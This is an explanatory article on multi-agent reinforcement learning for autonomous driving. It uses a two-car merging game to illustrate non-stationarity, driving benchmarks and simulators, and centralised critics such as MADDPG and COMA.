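# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: non-stationarity, opponent modelling and coordination without explicit communication

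## Driving as a game between several learners

Multi-agent reinforcement learning for autonomous driving is the study of driving policies that learn by trial and error in traffic where other drivers are also learning. A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what a driver observes into an action. Nearly all training happens in simulators, because the method needs far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026).

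Much of the earlier work trained one car at a time and treated the rest of the traffic as part of the environment. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, link that approach to self-centred and possibly aggressive driving. Letting the other cars learn too avoids this simplification but creates two difficulties. First, the result of an action depends on how the other cars drive, which changes as they train (non-stationarity). Second, a policy that coordinates well with the cars it trained alongside may fail to coordinate with others.

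### One car learning alone

A useful starting point is a single car with real settings from *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

The state is the whole situation, including where everything is, how fast it moves and where each driver wants to go. The car gets only an observation, which here is a list of 1,124 numbers: 11 about the car itself and its goal, seven for each of up to 31 neighbours within 50 metres, and seven for each of up to 128 nearby pieces of road. The policy picks an action ten times a second. Each action is a shift forwards, a much smaller shift sideways and a change of heading. The reward is +1 for getting within two metres of the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

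What the policy learns to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.99 per step, a goal four seconds away is worth about 0.67 now, and a goal eight seconds away about 0.45. Discounting therefore favours reaching the goal sooner, even though the reward doesn't include speed. Cornelisse and colleagues list this as an unwanted side effect.

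The policy outputs a probability for each action and starts out close to random. Training makes an action more likely if the return that follows is higher than the estimate from the critic, a second network that predicts the return from the present situation. If the critic estimates 0.50 and the return after light braking is 0.67, braking has an advantage of +0.17. Engineers use the critic only for training and discard it when the policy drives.

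The usual way to apply these advantages is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. The worry behind it is that one batch of experience can push a policy too far and wreck it. PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

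and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy braked with probability 0.30 and braking turned out well. Raising that probability improves the objective up to 0.36, and after that there is nothing more to gain from this batch. The clip does not forbid a larger step. It only removes the incentive for one. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it.

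PPO is also on-policy, meaning it learns from what the current policy has just done and then collects new experience. Cornelisse and colleagues collect about half a million steps per batch and 20 billion in total, or roughly 38,000 rounds of driving and updating the policy.

### Adding the other drivers

With several drivers the model becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple $(I, S, A, r, T)$:

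- $I$ is the set of $N$ agents, here the drivers.
- $S$ is the set of states.
- $A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_N$ is the set of joint actions, with one action from every driver.
- $r = (r_1, \dots, r_N)$ holds a separate reward function for each driver.
- $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action.

Most importantly, $T$ and every $r_i$ depend on the joint action, so driver 1 cannot predict the result of braking without some idea of what driver 2 is about to do.

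No driver sees the full state either. A lorry can hide a cyclist, and drivers can't see where another car is headed even when they can see the car. Each policy therefore acts on its own observation $o_i$ or on the history of its observations $h_i$. Papoudakis and colleagues report that using the history works better in experiments when much of the state is hidden. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this version of the game a partially observable stochastic game.

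Huh and Mohapatra also sort such games by how the agents' goals relate. In a cooperative game, such as a team of robots carrying a table, everyone shares a goal. In an adversarial game, such as chess, the goals are opposed. Cornelisse and colleagues call driving mixed-motive, which fits neither category, because each driver wants to reach their own destination without waiting but everyone loses if a failure to coordinate causes a crash or gridlock. A reward for arriving safely therefore doesn't fully determine how a policy should drive. The policy could earn it by driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, provided the other agents had learned to expect that.

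The literature often uses "opponent" for any other agent, a usage that comes from research on board games. Papoudakis and colleagues use the word even where agents cooperate. An "opponent model" is an estimate of another agent's goal, type or next action. Both terms can mislead, because other drivers usually aren't hostile.

Explicit communication means a channel that carries messages between vehicles, such as a radio link that one car uses to send another its intended route. Huh and Mohapatra represent such channels by attaching a graph to the game, with an edge between any two agents that can exchange messages. Without explicit communication, the graph has no edges, and drivers learn about each other only from motion and position. The system of Cornelisse and colleagues describes each neighbour with seven numbers, which give its relative position (two numbers), width, length, relative heading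 (two more) and speed, but not its goal. A driver can still show an intention by creeping forward or slowing early, but the others have to infer it.

### Two cars where the road narrows

A very small Markov game contains most of the difficulty. Two cars meet where the road narrows to fit only one at a time, and both drivers choose simultaneously whether to go or yield. The table lists car A's payoff first.

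| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Car A yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If B yields, A does better to go (3 against 0). If B goes, A does better to yield (1 against −10). The same holds for B. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither driver gains by changing its action alone. In one, A goes and B yields, and in the other, B goes and A yields. Both are worth 4 in total, and the payoffs give no basis for choosing between them. Both drivers prefer either equilibrium to the remaining outcomes, but each prefers the one in which it goes.

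A driver's best choice depends on the probability $p$ that the other car goes. Going has an expected payoff of $3(1-p) - 10p = 3 - 13p$, and yielding has an expected payoff of $p$. The two are equal at $p = 3/14$, about 21%. Going is better when $p$ is lower, and yielding is better when it is higher. If both drivers go with probability 3/14, neither can improve by changing strategy alone, so this is a third equilibrium. Each driver would average 0.21, less than the yielding driver gets in either of the stable outcomes, and about one meeting in 22 would end in a crash. This equilibrium is also unstable, because as soon as one driver goes slightly more often, the other's best reply is to yield every time.

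A rule such as "the car coming uphill goes first" would solve the game, and so would the opposite rule. Such a rule is a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if both drivers follow it. Two drivers who have learned opposite conventions will sometimes both go, and each will lose 10.

### Stand-ins for human drivers

Researchers commonly test these policies with a stand-in for the human driver of the other car, and a score means little unless the reader knows which stand-in was used.

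The simplest way to simulate other road users is log replay, in which they repeat recorded human trajectories and do not react. Their motion is realistic only while the tested car does roughly what the original driver did. In the merging game, a recorded car that went will go again whatever the tested car does, so the table has only one column. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, say that replay heavily overestimates how aggressive real drivers are, because replayed cars never give way.

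*AETHER* (2026), a testbed built from reconstructed real scenes, shows the size of the effect. Under log replay, 39 to 47% of its test episodes ended in a collision. Most of these collisions were not the fault of the tested planner (the program that chooses the car's path). Replayed cars drove into the tested car, nearly always from behind, when it was no longer where the original car had been. Only 6% of these collisions followed hard braking. With traffic that reacted, such collisions fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired episodes. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, which is not a significant change.

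Some evaluations therefore report at-fault collisions, which are those the benchmark's rules attribute to the tested vehicle. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that follows nuPlan, a benchmark described below. A tested car that is standing still is not at fault. A moving one is at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle or runs into one ahead. For contact from the side or from behind, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts against it. Cornelisse and colleagues use a shorter rule from another benchmark, NAVSIM, under which the tested car is at fault only if the other vehicle is in front at impact and the tested car is moving towards it. At-fault rates from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable. Both rules also depend on the geometry of the contact, not on who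 should have yielded. Under the shorter rule, a car that forces its way into a gap and is hit from behind is not at fault.

The other common stand-in is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for car-following that sets a simulated car's acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,(1 - \text{speed term} - \text{gap term}), \qquad \text{speed term} = (v/v_0)^{\delta}, \qquad \text{gap term} = (s^*/s)^2$$

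Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the desired gap. On an empty road the gap term vanishes and the car speeds up towards $v_0$. When the gap shrinks below $s^*$, the gap term exceeds 1 and the car brakes. The formula does not cover steering, so simulators keep IDM cars on the centre line of their lane. Unlike replayed cars, IDM cars react, but Montali and colleagues find them overly accommodating. In the merging game, a tested car that moves in front of an IDM car can expect to get the payoff of 3, and a policy may look good at merging only because the other car always brakes.

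Good driving can also score poorly in IDM traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) scored the recorded human drive out of 100. Among IDM cars, it got 75.86, well below the 91.64 of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that extends IDM. Among cars controlled by a learned model that can swerve and change lanes, the human drive got 94.25 and PDM-Closed 90.62. The ranking reversed when only the traffic changed, so the scores depend on the traffic as well as the planner. *CaRL* (2025) reports a similar drop for the human drive, from 93.5 in replayed traffic to 80.3 among IDM cars.

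### The benchmarks

nuPlan supplies the scores just quoted. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe it as 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with a simulator attached. Its tests are short, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) gives 15 seconds each, and they come in three modes. In the open-loop mode the planner only proposes a path, and the score is its closeness to what the human did. In the two closed-loop modes the planner actually moves the car, with the other vehicles either replayed or under IDM control. The difference is large. A network trained to imitate humans scored 0.90 in the open loop and 0.67 among IDM cars, while a plain IDM planner went from 0.30 to 0.76. Karnchanachari and colleagues concede that the IDM planner may have an unfair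 advantage there, since it shares its assumptions with the traffic. Pedestrians and cyclists are always recordings.

The closed-loop score multiplies a weighted average by factors that fall to zero for serious failures. The average covers time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The serious failures are at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and making no progress. A drive that earns 0.6 for progress and is otherwise faultless still scores 0.875, but one bad collision reduces the score to zero. The score measures little of a planner's ability to negotiate with other drivers. On Val14, a widely used set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed reaches about 92 out of 100 with little more than lane-following and collision checks.

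interPlan is an attempt to fix that, with 80 hand-designed scenes in which the planner has to deal with others. PDM-Closed drops to 41.68 on it, as Distelzweig and colleagues measured. But 80 scenes are few, and the traffic is still IDM with altered settings.

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains recorded scenes from six US cities, with nearly 487,000 training scenarios of about nine seconds each. Waymax is a fast simulator that runs these scenes with replayed or IDM traffic, and PufferDrive is a faster one that can load the same scenes. The usual measures are the shares of cars that reach their goal, collide or leave the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) counts a car as collided if it touches anything at any time, so its collision rate does not distinguish cars that caused a collision from cars that were hit. Nine seconds is also too short for a long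 negotiation, and in many scenes the recorded car does not have to coordinate with anyone. Cornelisse and colleagues, and Distelzweig and colleagues, therefore report results separately for the scenes with the most interaction.

CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator with cameras, laser scanners, weather, pedestrians and traffic lights. It can test whether a policy can drive from raw sensor images, whereas the other benchmarks here mostly give the policy a list of objects. Rendering makes CARLA slow for large-scale reinforcement learning, and Karnchanachari and colleagues object that its maps and traffic are less realistic than recorded data.

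The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) tests whether simulated road users behave like people. Given 1.1 seconds of a real scene, an entrant's model simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. Montali and colleagues take nine measurements, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road, and compute how probable the real outcome was based on the 32 simulations. If a car avoided collisions in the recording and in 24 of the 32 simulations, its collision likelihood is roughly 0.75. The realism score is a weighted average of the nine likelihoods, with collisions and road departures counting double. Even the real recording scored only 0.722 in the 2023 edition, and the formula has changed since, so scores from different years are not comparable.

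*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) contrasts nuPlan, which mostly checks a drive against safety thresholds, with WOSAC, which measures its likeness to human driving. Human-like driving is not always safe. Some drivers on real roads are distracted, as Montali and colleagues remark, and a perfectly realistic simulation would have to include them and their crashes.

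## Why other learners make the training target move

A car learning the merging game has to learn from experience how often the other car yields. If the other car is learning too, that rate changes while the first car is still estimating it. A choice that was right early in training can therefore be wrong later, even though the road and the payoffs stay the same.

### One driver's view of a shared game

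Take driver $i$, and write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone else. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$ never changes during training, because it only describes how cars move. But driver $i$ controls only $a_i$. A car that learns separately, with the rest of the traffic as part of its environment, experiences an average over whatever the others tend to do:

$$\hat{T}_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

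$$\hat{r}_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ is the probability that the others' current policies produce that combination of actions. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) set out the problem this way in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Everything in the two sums is fixed except $\pi_{-i}$, which changes whenever the others learn. The effective transition function and the effective reward change with it, which is called non-stationarity. For example, if other cars usually slow down when driver $i$ edges forward, this action usually leads to an open gap, but it leads to a blocked road once they learn to hold their speed.

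The merging game ends after one move, so only the immediate reward matters. If the other car yields with probability $q$, going is worth $13q - 10$ on average and yielding is worth $1 - q$. The two are equal at $q = 11/14$, about 79%, which is the earlier threshold written in terms of $q$. At $q = 0.9$, going is worth 1.7 and yielding 0.1. At $q = 0.5$, going is worth −3.5 and yielding 0.5.

The average payoff of a car that always goes would fall from 1.7 to −3.5 without any change in the car's own behaviour. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) defines the problem as an agent's expected return changing while its own policy and the underlying game stay fixed.

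A driver can be unpredictable without making the training target move. If the other car yields at random 90% of the time and never learns, the first car faces a single-agent problem with some chance in it, and ordinary single-agent methods are enough. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) make this point in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* and also distinguish slow change from abrupt change. A car that learns in small steps changes slowly, while one that switches to a different policy between two encounters changes abruptly.

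### Two cars that learn at the same time

Now let both cars learn. Car A yields with probability $y_A$ and car B with probability $y_B$. A's expected payoff is

$$y_A(1 - y_B) + (1 - y_A)(13y_B - 10),$$

and its slope with respect to $y_A$ is $11 - 14y_B$. B's slope is $11 - 14y_A$. The direction in which each car should change therefore depends entirely on the other car. Suppose each car follows its own slope in steps of 0.02, both update at once, and they start at 0.6 and 0.5.

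| Step | A yields | B yields | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.552 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.582 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.593 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.857 | 0.588 | 0.268 |
| 5 | 0.912 | 0.568 | 0.344 |
| 6 | 0.973 | 0.533 | 0.440 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.481 | 0.519 |

At first both cars learn to yield more. By step 3, A yields more than 11/14 of the time, so B's slope changes sign and B starts to yield less. A always yields from step 7 onwards. B's yielding probability then falls by 0.06 a step, and after about 15 steps B goes every time.

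The gap grows by 28% a step (0.02 × 14 = 0.28) until A reaches its limit. An initial difference of 0.1 is enough to determine which car gets priority, and swapping the starting points produces the opposite convention. Both cars would settle at 11/14, the unstable third equilibrium, only if they started exactly equal. Real learners estimate their slopes from a limited number of meetings, so chance in the early batches can determine which convention a training run reaches.

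These two cars settle down, but Yan and Liu (2026) point out in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that drivers who each follow their own gradient in a general Markov game may never converge. To avoid this, they look for driving rewards that make the game a potential game. In such a game, whenever a single driver changes policy, a shared function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that driver's own return. Drivers who each follow the gradient of their own return are therefore all doing gradient ascent on the potential.

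Yan and Liu build each driver's reward from two parts. One depends only on the driver's own motion, such as speed or comfort, and the other is shared equally by each pair of drivers, such as a collision penalty. The merging game fits this form if each driver gets 2 for going, plus a shared term of −12 if both go, 1 if exactly one goes and 0 if neither does. The potential is then 3 when one car goes, 0 when both yield and −8 when both go. The two conventions both maximise the potential, so a guarantee of convergence does not determine who goes first.

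Yan and Liu's extension to driving over time is less convincing. The proof assumes that when one car changes its policy, the other cars' trajectories stay the same, because one car's controls do not move another car. But a driver who brakes for a car cutting in follows a different trajectory, which changes that driver's speed and comfort rewards. The argument works for cars that follow fixed plans but is doubtful for cars that react. Yan and Liu also avoid separate learning in their experiments by training one shared network to increase the potential directly.

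### What goes wrong in training

Many single-agent methods store experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. Each entry records a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. Reusing entries reduces the data needed and makes neural network training steadier, but it assumes that old entries still describe the environment. With several learners, they describe what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "old combinations of policies".

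Suppose half of car A's buffer dates from when B yielded 90% of the time and half from when B yielded 50% of the time. The average payoff for going in the buffer is then −0.9, which would be correct if B yielded 70% of the time, but B never did. If B currently yields 90% of the time, A will learn from the buffer to yield, which earns 0.1, when going would earn 1.7.

Foerster and colleagues tested two corrections. The first weights each stored experience by the probability that the other agents would act the same way now, divided by the probability at the time. If the whole buffer dates from $q = 0.9$ and B now yields half the time, successful merges get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and crashes get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average is −3.5, which is correct, but a few rare crashes now dominate the estimate and make it noisy. Foerster and colleagues capped the weights at 2, which makes the estimate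 more stable but less accurate. On its own, the cap would give −0.5 here.

Their other correction, a "fingerprint", adds the training iteration and the current rate of random exploration to the network's observations so that it can distinguish old data from new. In small StarCraft battles, with three or five units on each side, the fingerprint helped networks without memory a great deal, while the weights helped them only slightly. Networks with memory gained less because they could already identify early experience from how random everyone's moves looked. The obvious fix, removing the buffer altogether, was worse on this task than training on stale data in every case.

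The critic has a similar problem. Suppose A has been going every time against a car that yields 90% of the time, and its critic's estimate is now 1.7. B then drops to yielding 50% of the time. Going now averages 5.2 less than the critic's estimate. Yielding, now the better choice, is worth 0.5, which is also below the estimate, by 1.2. The critic's error is the same for both actions, so yielding still ranks above going. But wrong estimates add noise, and many methods use the critic's prediction in place of later rewards not yet observed, which spreads the error to earlier decisions.

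Separate learners also lose convergence guarantees. The standard proof for Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of every action, assumes fixed transition probabilities and rewards, and separate learners violate that assumption. Even so, Foerster and colleagues note that separate learning often works in practice, though much of the evidence they had predated deep networks.

In some games, learners that keep responding to each other never settle on fixed strategies. Papoudakis and colleagues use repeated rock-paper-scissors as their example. If one player favours paper, the other learns scissors. The first then learns rock, the second paper, the first scissors and the second rock, which leads the first back to paper. Both players learn correctly from recent experience throughout. The merging game doesn't cycle in this way because both cars benefit from avoiding a crash.

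### Why on-policy methods suffer less

PPO is on-policy, so the experience it trains on is at most about one batch out of date. Its clipping also limits how much the other cars' policies are likely to change between batches.

*Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) splits the change in what an agent experiences into a part caused by its own update and a part caused by everyone else's. The usual guarantee that small policy steps improve performance covers only the agent's own part. Sun and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting the total change across all agents, with a penalty proportional to $N\alpha$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $\alpha$ is the sum of their policy changes. If every agent changes by the same fixed amount, $\alpha$ also grows with $N$, so doubling the number of cars quadruples the penalty.

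The clip should therefore be tighter when more agents are learning. For example, suppose one of two cars, B, yields 90% of the time and finds that going brings a higher reward. With a clip of 0.2, B has an incentive to cut its yielding probability to 0.72 in one batch, which is below the 11/14 at which A's best choice switches. With a clip of 0.1, the incentive ends at 0.81, before A's best choice changes. Sun and colleagues found in experiments that the best clipping range depends heavily on the number of agents. But their proof is for teams that share one reward, and drivers have separate rewards.

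*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman et al., 2025) gives a rare direct measurement of how additional learners affect training, although its cars learn which route to take, not how to steer. Each simulated day, 22 drivers choose between two routes. When one learning car replaces a human driver, every algorithm tested finds the best route quickly. With ten learning cars, five of the seven algorithms fail to settle after thousands of simulated days, and failures begin with only three to five learners. Independent PPO and MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised critic, converge slowly. The average trip takes 53.1 seconds before the ten learning cars arrive. After training, it takes 57.4 seconds with independent PPO, 54.0 with MAPPO and between 67.0 and 71.8 with the other five.

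The change from one learner to ten makes this good evidence that simultaneous learning causes the problem. The evidence that on-policy learning fixes it is weaker, because two of the failing algorithms, QMIX and VDN, are designed for teams with a shared reward, which Psarou and colleagues suspect is why they failed. PPO is nonetheless a common choice for learning to drive among other learners. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), for example, names non-stationarity as the difficulty in training every vehicle in a scene at once, and uses PPO.

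### A different problem after training stops

Once engineers freeze all the policies, the training target stops moving, but a policy can still fail because its new partners differ from those it trained with. For example, if the car that learned to go every time in one run of the merging game is paired with the car that learned to go every time in the opposite run, they crash every time they meet, even though neither is still learning and each therefore faces a stationary environment.

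This mismatch needs different tests and remedies. A smooth training curve doesn't rule it out, because the curve measures performance with the training partners. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports an example in which policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* checks for the problem by putting its policy among replayed human trajectories and by pairing policies from separate training runs (cross-play).

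The term "non-stationarity" is also used for changes that don't come from other agents learning. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) uses it for a highway merging task in which the experimenters vary traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. Some of the test conditions never appear in training. Success on this task would be useful on real roads, but it would not show that a method can cope with other learners.

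Real drivers can also adapt to the automated cars, so the training target can move again after deployment. Psarou and colleagues simulated this by letting human drivers switch routes with a probability of 10%. Independent PPO still converged, but on a worse outcome, as traffic drifted from the faster equilibrium to the slower one and the average trip time rose from 57.4 to 70.1 seconds.

### What changing partners can teach

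Training with changing partners also has advantages. The other cars drive almost at random early in training and become more competent later, so the learner gets a curriculum without anyone designing one. It also meets more kinds of driving than a single fixed traffic model offers. Huh and Mohapatra list robustness to changes in the population among the benefits of learning with others. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) credits large-scale self-play, in which copies of one policy drive together, with making policies robust to unfamiliar partners.

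Yan and Liu's experiments offer some support. They trained one policy to drive both a car joining a motorway and the eight cars around it, and compared it with a policy that learned alone among IDM cars. Over 500 test scenarios, the jointly trained policy had no collisions, whether it drove among copies of itself or among IDM cars. The policy that learned alone collided more often overall and drove less smoothly. But the jointly trained policy also learned to drive in nine positions at once, so the changing partners may not explain the whole difference.

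*DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent benefit from self-play. Its self-play versions controlled the tested car and up to ten others, with some IDM cars mixed in. Their average scores over six closed-loop evaluations were between 92.2 and 93.1, comparable to the score of a policy trained as the only learner, although the self-play versions had twice as many updates.

Variety also has limited value if a policy can't tell its partners apart. Suppose half the cars in the merging game yield 90% of the time and half yield 50%. A driver that can't tell the two groups apart does best by always yielding, for an average of 0.3, while one that can goes when it meets the first group and yields to the second, for an average of 1.1.

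### Ways to deal with it

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the remedies by how much they assume about the other agent. In the merging game, the five classes would look roughly like this:

| Approach | What car A does |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Treats B's yielding rate as fixed and averages over all past meetings |
| Forget | Relies mainly on recent meetings |
| Respond to a target opponent | Prepares for an assumed type of driver; if B is out to minimise A's payoff, A yields 93% of the time |
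| Learn an opponent model | Estimates B's current policy and goes if B yields more than 79% of the time |
| Theory of mind | Also estimates what B expects A to do |

More sophisticated methods aren't always better. Forgetting takes little computation and works when B changes slowly, but it discards knowledge that would be useful if B returned to an old habit. Modelling B takes more computation, and the model can be wrong.

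Papoudakis and colleagues group the deep-learning methods differently, into five categories. Centralised critics see every agent's observations and actions during training, so they can account for changes in the others' behaviour. Self-play against past as well as current copies exposes a policy to a wider range of partners. Opponent modelling and explicit communication are the third and fourth categories. The fifth, meta-learning, searches for initial network weights that can adapt to a changed opponent after only a few updates. None of the methods in their 2019 survey had been tested with a changing number of agents, which is a problem for driving because cars constantly enter and leave traffic.

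More recently, researchers have also tried to choose training data that disturbs the other learners less. In *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to generate example trajectories and theoretical bounds on non-stationarity to improve them. Their work is on mobile systems in general, not driving.

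Other learners' behaviour changes according to a learning process, as B's did in the table of steps above, and Huh and Mohapatra stress that it is not random noise. Another agent can therefore in principle predict the change. In opponent shaping, an agent goes further and chooses its own learning step by considering how that step will change the other agent's.

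## Centralised training and rewards that count other drivers

In centralised training with decentralised execution, engineers train driving policies using information about every car, including what each one is about to do. A simulator holds this information in memory, but a driver on the road can't look it up, so after training each car drives using only its own observations.

The extra information available in training usually goes into the critic, because a policy needs a critic only while it learns. It can also be used to change the reward, so that a car's reward rises when its neighbours do well. Many systems do both, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

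### A critic that takes in everyone's actions

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced the best-known early version, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Every car has its own policy $\mu_i$, which outputs one definite action for each observation $o_i$, and its own critic $Q_i$. Training repeats three steps:

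1. All the cars drive. The simulator stores what each car observed, what it did, what reward it received and what it observed next.
2. Car $i$'s critic takes in all the observations, written $x$, and all the actions, and predicts car $i$'s return. Training moves this prediction towards a target, which is the actual reward plus the discounted prediction for the next step.
3. Car $i$'s policy shifts its action in whichever direction raises the critic's prediction, while the other cars' actions stay as the simulator recorded them.

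The target in step 2 and the policy gradient in step 3 are

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(x', a_1', \dots, a_N')$$

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\big]$$

Here $\theta_i$ denotes the policy's weights. Delayed copies of all the policies produce the next actions $a'$, and a delayed copy of the critic, $Q_i'$, scores them. After training, the policies can drive without the critics because each $\mu_i$ takes only $o_i$ as input.

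In the merging game, car A's centralised critic has four values to learn: 3 if A goes and B yields, 1 if A yields and B goes, 0 if both yield and −10 if both go. These values stay fixed however B's policy changes. A local critic, which receives only A's own observation and action, has to learn a single value for going, and that value falls from 1.7 to −3.5 when B drops from yielding 90% of the time to 50%. Lowe and colleagues explain that, more generally, once the critic has everyone's actions as input, the next state no longer depends on the policies that produced them. Old experience also stays valid, so a stored meeting in which A went, B yielded and A got 3 still gives the correct reward for those actions.

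But A still has to choose without knowing B's action, so it must average the entries, weighted by how likely B is to take each action. This average changes with B's policy. As before, going is better only while B yields more than 11/14 of the time. A central critic therefore makes the value estimates more stable, but A's best action can still change when B's policy does.

Papoudakis and colleagues write that each agent in MADDPG perceives the environment as stationary. This is true of the next state and the immediate reward, but not of the value of a joint action in games longer than one move. That value includes later rewards, which depend on how all the cars drive from then on. If B used to brake after a near miss and no longer does, A's central critic has to relearn the value of causing one.

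Step 3 can also reintroduce stale data, because it takes the other cars' actions from the replay buffer. The previous section's buffer mixes meetings from when B yielded 90% of the time with meetings from when it yielded 50% of the time. A's critic may have all four entries right, but the update averages them over B's old actions. A therefore still learns to yield, even if B is back to yielding 90% of the time and A should go.

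### The price is noise

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the choice between a central and a local critic as a trade-off. A central critic's value estimates are less biased when policies change, but the policy updates are noisier. In the game, if B yields 90% of the time, a local critic that has learned this always values going at 1.7 for A. The central critic values it at 3 when B yields and −10 when B doesn't, which averages to the same 1.7 but with a standard deviation of 3.9.

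*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this formally. Centralised and local critics that use the agents' histories produce the same policy gradient on average, but centralised critics give higher variance. The paper concludes that central critics "cannot meaningfully mitigate cooperation issues". Critics that use the simulator's true state can bias the gradient. Critics that use both the state and the history often performed well, but no variant was best on every task.

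This weakens part of the original case for MADDPG. Lowe and colleagues had worried about noise, and gave an example in which $N$ agents with two actions each get a reward only if they all choose the same one. The chance that a single sample points the policies in the right direction then shrinks in proportion to $0.5^N$. Giving the critic everyone's actions makes its predictions more accurate, but the policy still doesn't receive those actions, so its updates still have to average over them.

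### Team rewards and the problem of credit

Three other methods became standard alongside MADDPG, and two of them assume that all agents share one reward. Adding the two payoffs makes the merging game fit that assumption. The team gets 4 if exactly one car goes, 0 if both yield and −20 if both go.

When cars share a reward, it is hard to tell how much each car's action contributed to it. Suppose each car goes half the time and the team averages −3. If both cars yield in one meeting, the team gets 0, which is 3 above the average. A plain critic therefore credits each car with +3 for yielding, although the team would have scored higher if one of them had gone.

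Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, addressed this with a method known as COMA. It compares what happened with what the car's own policy would have achieved on average, while everyone else's actions stay fixed:

$$A^a(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u'))$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the joint action, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ the actions of all agents except $a$, and $\tau^a$ agent $a$'s history. When both cars yield, car A's baseline is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, so its advantage is 0 − 2 = −2, meaning that yielding was a mistake given what B did. If B had gone, the baseline would have been 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−20) = −8, and the advantage of yielding would have been 4 − (−8) = +12.

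Averaged over B's two actions, yielding scores +5 with both COMA and the plain critic. The baseline doesn't change the expected direction of learning, but it assigns credit to the meetings where yielding helped, and in this example it lowers the variance of A's update by about a third. COMA also evaluates one car at a time, so when both cars yield, it pushes both towards going next time, even though both going is the worst outcome.

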